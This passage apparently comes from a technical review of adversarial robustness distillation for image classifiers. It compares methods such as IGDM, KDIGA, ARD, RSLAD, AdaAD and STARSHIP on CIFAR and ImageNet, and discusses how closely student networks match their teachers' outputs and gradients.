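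Even a small difference in gradients can matter at the edge of the ball. Let $g$ be the difference between the two networks' gradients for one class. The worst perturbation moves each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of $g$'s sign, which changes the gap by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, $\|g\|_1$ can be up to $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ times the Euclidean length of $g$. At a radius of 8/255, a Euclidean difference of 0.1 in the gradient of a class's probability could widen the gap by as much as 0.17.

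### Distances on CIFAR-100

Lee and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between student and teacher outputs for ResNet-18 students of the BDM-AT teacher. They used random noise and a 20-step attack, both with a radius of 8/255. They also measured the distance between the networks' input gradients and the cosine of the angle between them:

| Training | Output distance, random noise | Output distance, attack | Gradient distance | Gradient cosine | AutoAttack accuracy |
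|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 0.2392 | 0.2848 | 0.142 | 0.439 | 24.77% |
| ARD with IGDM | 0.1312 | 0.1533 | 0.101 | 0.571 | 28.79% |
| RSLAD | 0.1903 | 0.2375 | 0.118 | 0.492 | 26.76% |
| RSLAD with IGDM | 0.1233 | 0.1516 | 0.096 | 0.582 | 29.78% |
| AdaAD | 0.1794 | 0.2529 | 0.107 | 0.567 | 28.06% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 0.1294 | 0.1857 | 0.086 | 0.643 | 30.32% |

IGDM reduced the distance under attack by 46% for ARD, 36% for RSLAD and 27% for AdaAD. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 4.0, 3.0 and 2.3 percentage points respectively, with no loss of clean accuracy. Even the best cosine, 0.643, corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, so the gradients are still far from aligned.

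IGDM's benefit depends on the teacher. For AdaAD students, it cut the attacked distance from 0.3400 to 0.2002 with the IKL-AT teacher, but only from 0.2028 to 0.1833 with LTD. With IGDM, the distance was between 0.18 and 0.21 for all three teachers, so it helped most where the student was furthest from its teacher without it.

The accuracy gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 with the LTD teacher, between 0.7 and 1.2 points for the same three methods. Lee and colleagues also tuned IGDM's weight by grid search for each setting but kept the base methods at their published settings, which favours IGDM. But the exact weight seems to matter little. With ARD and the BDM-AT teacher, every weight from 40 to 300 gave an AutoAttack accuracy between 28.4% and 28.8%.

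Adding IGDM to ordinary adversarial training gave the largest gain, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 18.86% to 29.16%. However, the 18.86% baseline is weak. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* reports 24.68% for ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture on CIFAR-100.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the student benefits from copying the teacher's response or just from becoming smoother. They replaced the difference between the teacher's outputs at two points with zero, which trains the student to give the same output at both, much as TRADES does. Added to ARD, this raised AutoAttack accuracy to 25.98% at best, and clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 52.21%. IGDM reached 28.79% with clean accuracy intact. The variation in the teacher's output around an image therefore contains information that a constant target lacks.

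### What the distances can and cannot show

The distances under attack are not strictly comparable across methods, because Lee and colleagues attacked each student with its own method's search, and only AdaAD's search looks for inputs where the student and teacher disagree, which is what the distance measures. The results under attack therefore misleadingly make AdaAD look less faithful than RSLAD (0.2529 compared with 0.2375). Under random noise, which is the same for every student, AdaAD is closer to the teacher.

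Comparing a method with and without IGDM is safer because the search objective stays the same. Still, the 46% reduction for ARD was measured at points found by an attack with a different objective, and the reduction could be smaller where the teacher and student disagree most. Running one long joint search on all six students would show whether it is.

The figures are also average L2 distances, whereas the confidence gap is the largest difference for any class anywhere in the ball. If the distances are between probabilities, as their size suggests, the largest class difference at a point cannot exceed the L2 distance there. For AdaAD with IGDM, where the average distance is 0.1857, the largest class difference at that distance would be 0.13 if only two classes differed and 0.019 if all 100 differed equally. The average distance is not an upper bound on the confidence gap, because the attack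 may miss points with larger differences and the worst images have distances above the average.

### Matching gradients directly

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, compute the gradients directly. Their method, KDIGA, adds this term to standard distillation on clean images:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y, q(x)) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y, p(x))\big\|_2$$

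KDIGA does not search for perturbations, but it has to differentiate the student's gradient a second time to update the weights. Shao and colleagues used a TRADES-trained WideResNet as the teacher and a MobileNetV2 as the student on CIFAR-10. They also measured how far the cross-entropy departs from its linear approximation at the worst point of the ball:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gradient distance | Worst linear error |
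|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 92.56% | 5.97% | 1.958 | 10.29 |
| KDIGA | 93.03% | 17.81% | 0.587 | 4.91 |
| ARD | 91.65% | 20.73% | 0.569 | 3.03 |
| ARD with KDIGA on perturbed images | 90.67% | 27.50% | 0.377 | 2.44 |

The KDIGA student does not match its teacher closely. The teacher has 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.68% under PGD, and the difference in clean accuracy means the two networks predict different classes on at least 8% of clean images. All the students trained with a weight of 0.5 on the true label, which helps explain their high clean accuracy and poor robustness.

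The last column also gives reason for caution about IGDM's linearity test. Because cross-entropy is logarithmic, an error of 2.44 means that the linear approximation gets the true class's probability wrong by a factor of about 11. These students are less robust than IGDM's, and the two groups measured different outputs, but a remainder of about 1% under random noise still does not rule out a much larger one at the worst point.

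Shao and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the two networks' cross-entropies at a perturbed point. The bound contains both networks' linear errors, the gradient distance, and the sum of the two clean losses. The triangle inequality requires only the difference between the clean losses, so the bound is looser than necessary and can be large even for identical networks.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ARD did not converge in the KDIGA experiments, while KDIGA transferred some robustness to the student. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the teacher and a ResNet-18 as the student, the student's AutoAttack accuracy was 45.9% at a radius of 0.001 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), close to the teacher's 47.5%. At a radius of 0.01, the student's accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 30.0% for the teacher. A wider gap at the larger radius is expected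 from a method that matches only the slope at the clean image.

Lee and colleagues tested direct matching and found it much worse than IGDM. Added to ARD on CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.77% to 25.33% at best. When its weight was large enough to bring the gradient distance down to 0.104, near IGDM's 0.101, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 22.85% and clean accuracy to 51.30%. They attribute this to optimisation, arguing that input gradients are low-level features and that matching them is like matching images pixel by pixel. Shao and colleagues got a clear gain from combining direct matching with ARD, but their ARD baseline was far weaker and left more room for improvement.

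### Matching many points, or matching statistics

Another approach compares the networks at several points in each ball. Nguyen-Duc, Le and colleagues, in *Adversarial local distribution regularization for knowledge distillation*, attack the teacher to find four points at once. Their search moves each point towards places where the teacher's output differs most from its clean output, and also pushes the points apart so that they do not all end up in the same place. The student then learns to reduce

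$$\big(\log p_y(x') - \log q_y(x')\big)^2$$

averaged over the points. This is the squared difference between the two networks' cross-entropies.

The loss depends only on the true class. Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the student gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and the first class is correct. The loss is then zero, but the gap is 0.5. KDIGA's gradient term has the same weakness because it uses the gradient of the same cross-entropy.

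Nguyen-Duc and colleagues aimed for higher clean accuracy and do not report robust accuracy or a difference in confidence. They did compare the perturbations that move an image across each network's decision boundary. Their method made these perturbations more similar in length and direction, but similarity in direction stayed below about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A joint search could still benefit from using several points that repel one another, which would make it harder for a student to match its teacher only at the points one search usually finds.

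STARSHIP, Dong and colleagues' method from the section on searches, matches statistics over a batch of images. They observed that robust accuracy falls as what they call the variance gap grows, which is the difference between a network's feature variance on perturbed images and on clean ones. Much of that correlation is unsurprising, because they produced it by increasing the attack radius, which changes features more and causes more mistakes in any network. Better evidence is that the variance gap was larger in an RSLAD student than in its teacher across the radii they tested.

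STARSHIP starts from AdaAD's loss and adds three terms:

- One matches the covariance of the student's features to the teacher's, over clean and perturbed images together.
- One matches the two networks' Gram matrices, which contain the inner product of the predictions for every pair of images in the batch.
- One makes the student's own statistics on perturbed images resemble those on clean images.

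On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 student, the covariance term raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.27% to 52.43%. Adding the Gram matrices raised it to 53.12%, and all three terms together gave 53.78%. Clean accuracy rose from 84.13% to 86.47%.

A student can match the teacher's statistics without matching its predictions. If the teacher gives one image a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.6, and the student reverses them, the mean and variance are identical but the gap is 0.3 on both images. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that covariance does not depend on the order of the images, and that Gram matrices do not depend on the order of the classes. STARSHIP therefore still needs its ordinary prediction-matching loss. The third term doesn't involve the teacher and may widen the gap wherever the teacher's output changes. The paper's evidence of a closer match is a set of images showing that student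 and teacher attend to similar regions, which is weak evidence that their confidence is similar.

### Why the student still differs on clean images

Much of the distance that remains after IGDM probably exists before any attack. Random noise changes a nearly linear network's output very little, because the effects of thousands of small random changes mostly cancel. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the worst perturbation of a 3,072-value image changes a linear output about 77 times as much as typical noise does. The distances under random noise should therefore be close to those on clean images. For AdaAD with IGDM, the distance was 0.1294 under noise and 0.1857 under attack, so about 70% of the distance under attack would already exist on clean images. The teacher also has 72.58% clean accuracy and this student 64.44%, so they disagree on at least 8% of clean images.

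A student's smaller size explains only part of the remaining gap. Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20 into an identical ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, so the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution. Yet the two networks agreed on only 78.95% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000 epochs. Switching to Adam, another common optimizer, made agreement worse.

In a further experiment, the student started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training settled on a poor solution with 25% or less of the teacher's weights, but agreement rose to nearly 100% with 37.5% or more. Starting from the teacher's untrained weights made no difference. These results support making the student a pruned copy of its teacher where the architecture allows it, which also helps differential verification. An engineer should copy the batch normalization statistics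 along with the weights, because networks with identical weights can give different outputs if these statistics differ.

Training on more varied images can make it harder for a student to learn to match its teacher. When Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of the altered training images. Adversarial distillation probably has a similar problem, since it generates new perturbed images at every step.

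They also warn that two accurate networks often agree even if neither learned from the other. As a control, they distilled a student from a different teacher and compared it with the original teacher. It often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the original teacher's own student did. The same control would show how much of IGDM's smaller distance comes from copying a particular teacher rather than from being a better classifier.

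*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) later reported that students tend to exaggerate differences in their teacher's confidence. On image datasets, the effect was most consistent where the teacher's confidence was low, and training for about twice as long did not remove it. These experiments used standard distillation, but an engineer could check for the same pattern on perturbed images. If the student's logits are too spread out, temperature scaling fitted to the teacher's outputs would narrow the gap.

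A student that agrees with its teacher on one kind of input may not agree with it on another. Stanton and colleagues got their best test agreement, 86%, with mixup, which trains on blends of two images. But *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that students trained with mixup matched their teachers about four times worse on blended images than on real ones.

Recent work on adversarial distillation still concentrates on accuracy. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, from October 2026, reports neither calibration error nor agreement between teacher and student. Its method trains the student at each perturbed point to match both the teacher's output there, with a weight of 0.7, and the teacher's output at a separate point that the search finds for the teacher, with a weight of 0.3. Adding the second target raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10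 from 51.83% to 52.46%. If the teacher's confidence is 0.6 at the perturbed point and 0.9 at the other, the best fit to both is 0.69, so even perfect training leaves the student's confidence 0.09 above the teacher's at the perturbed point.
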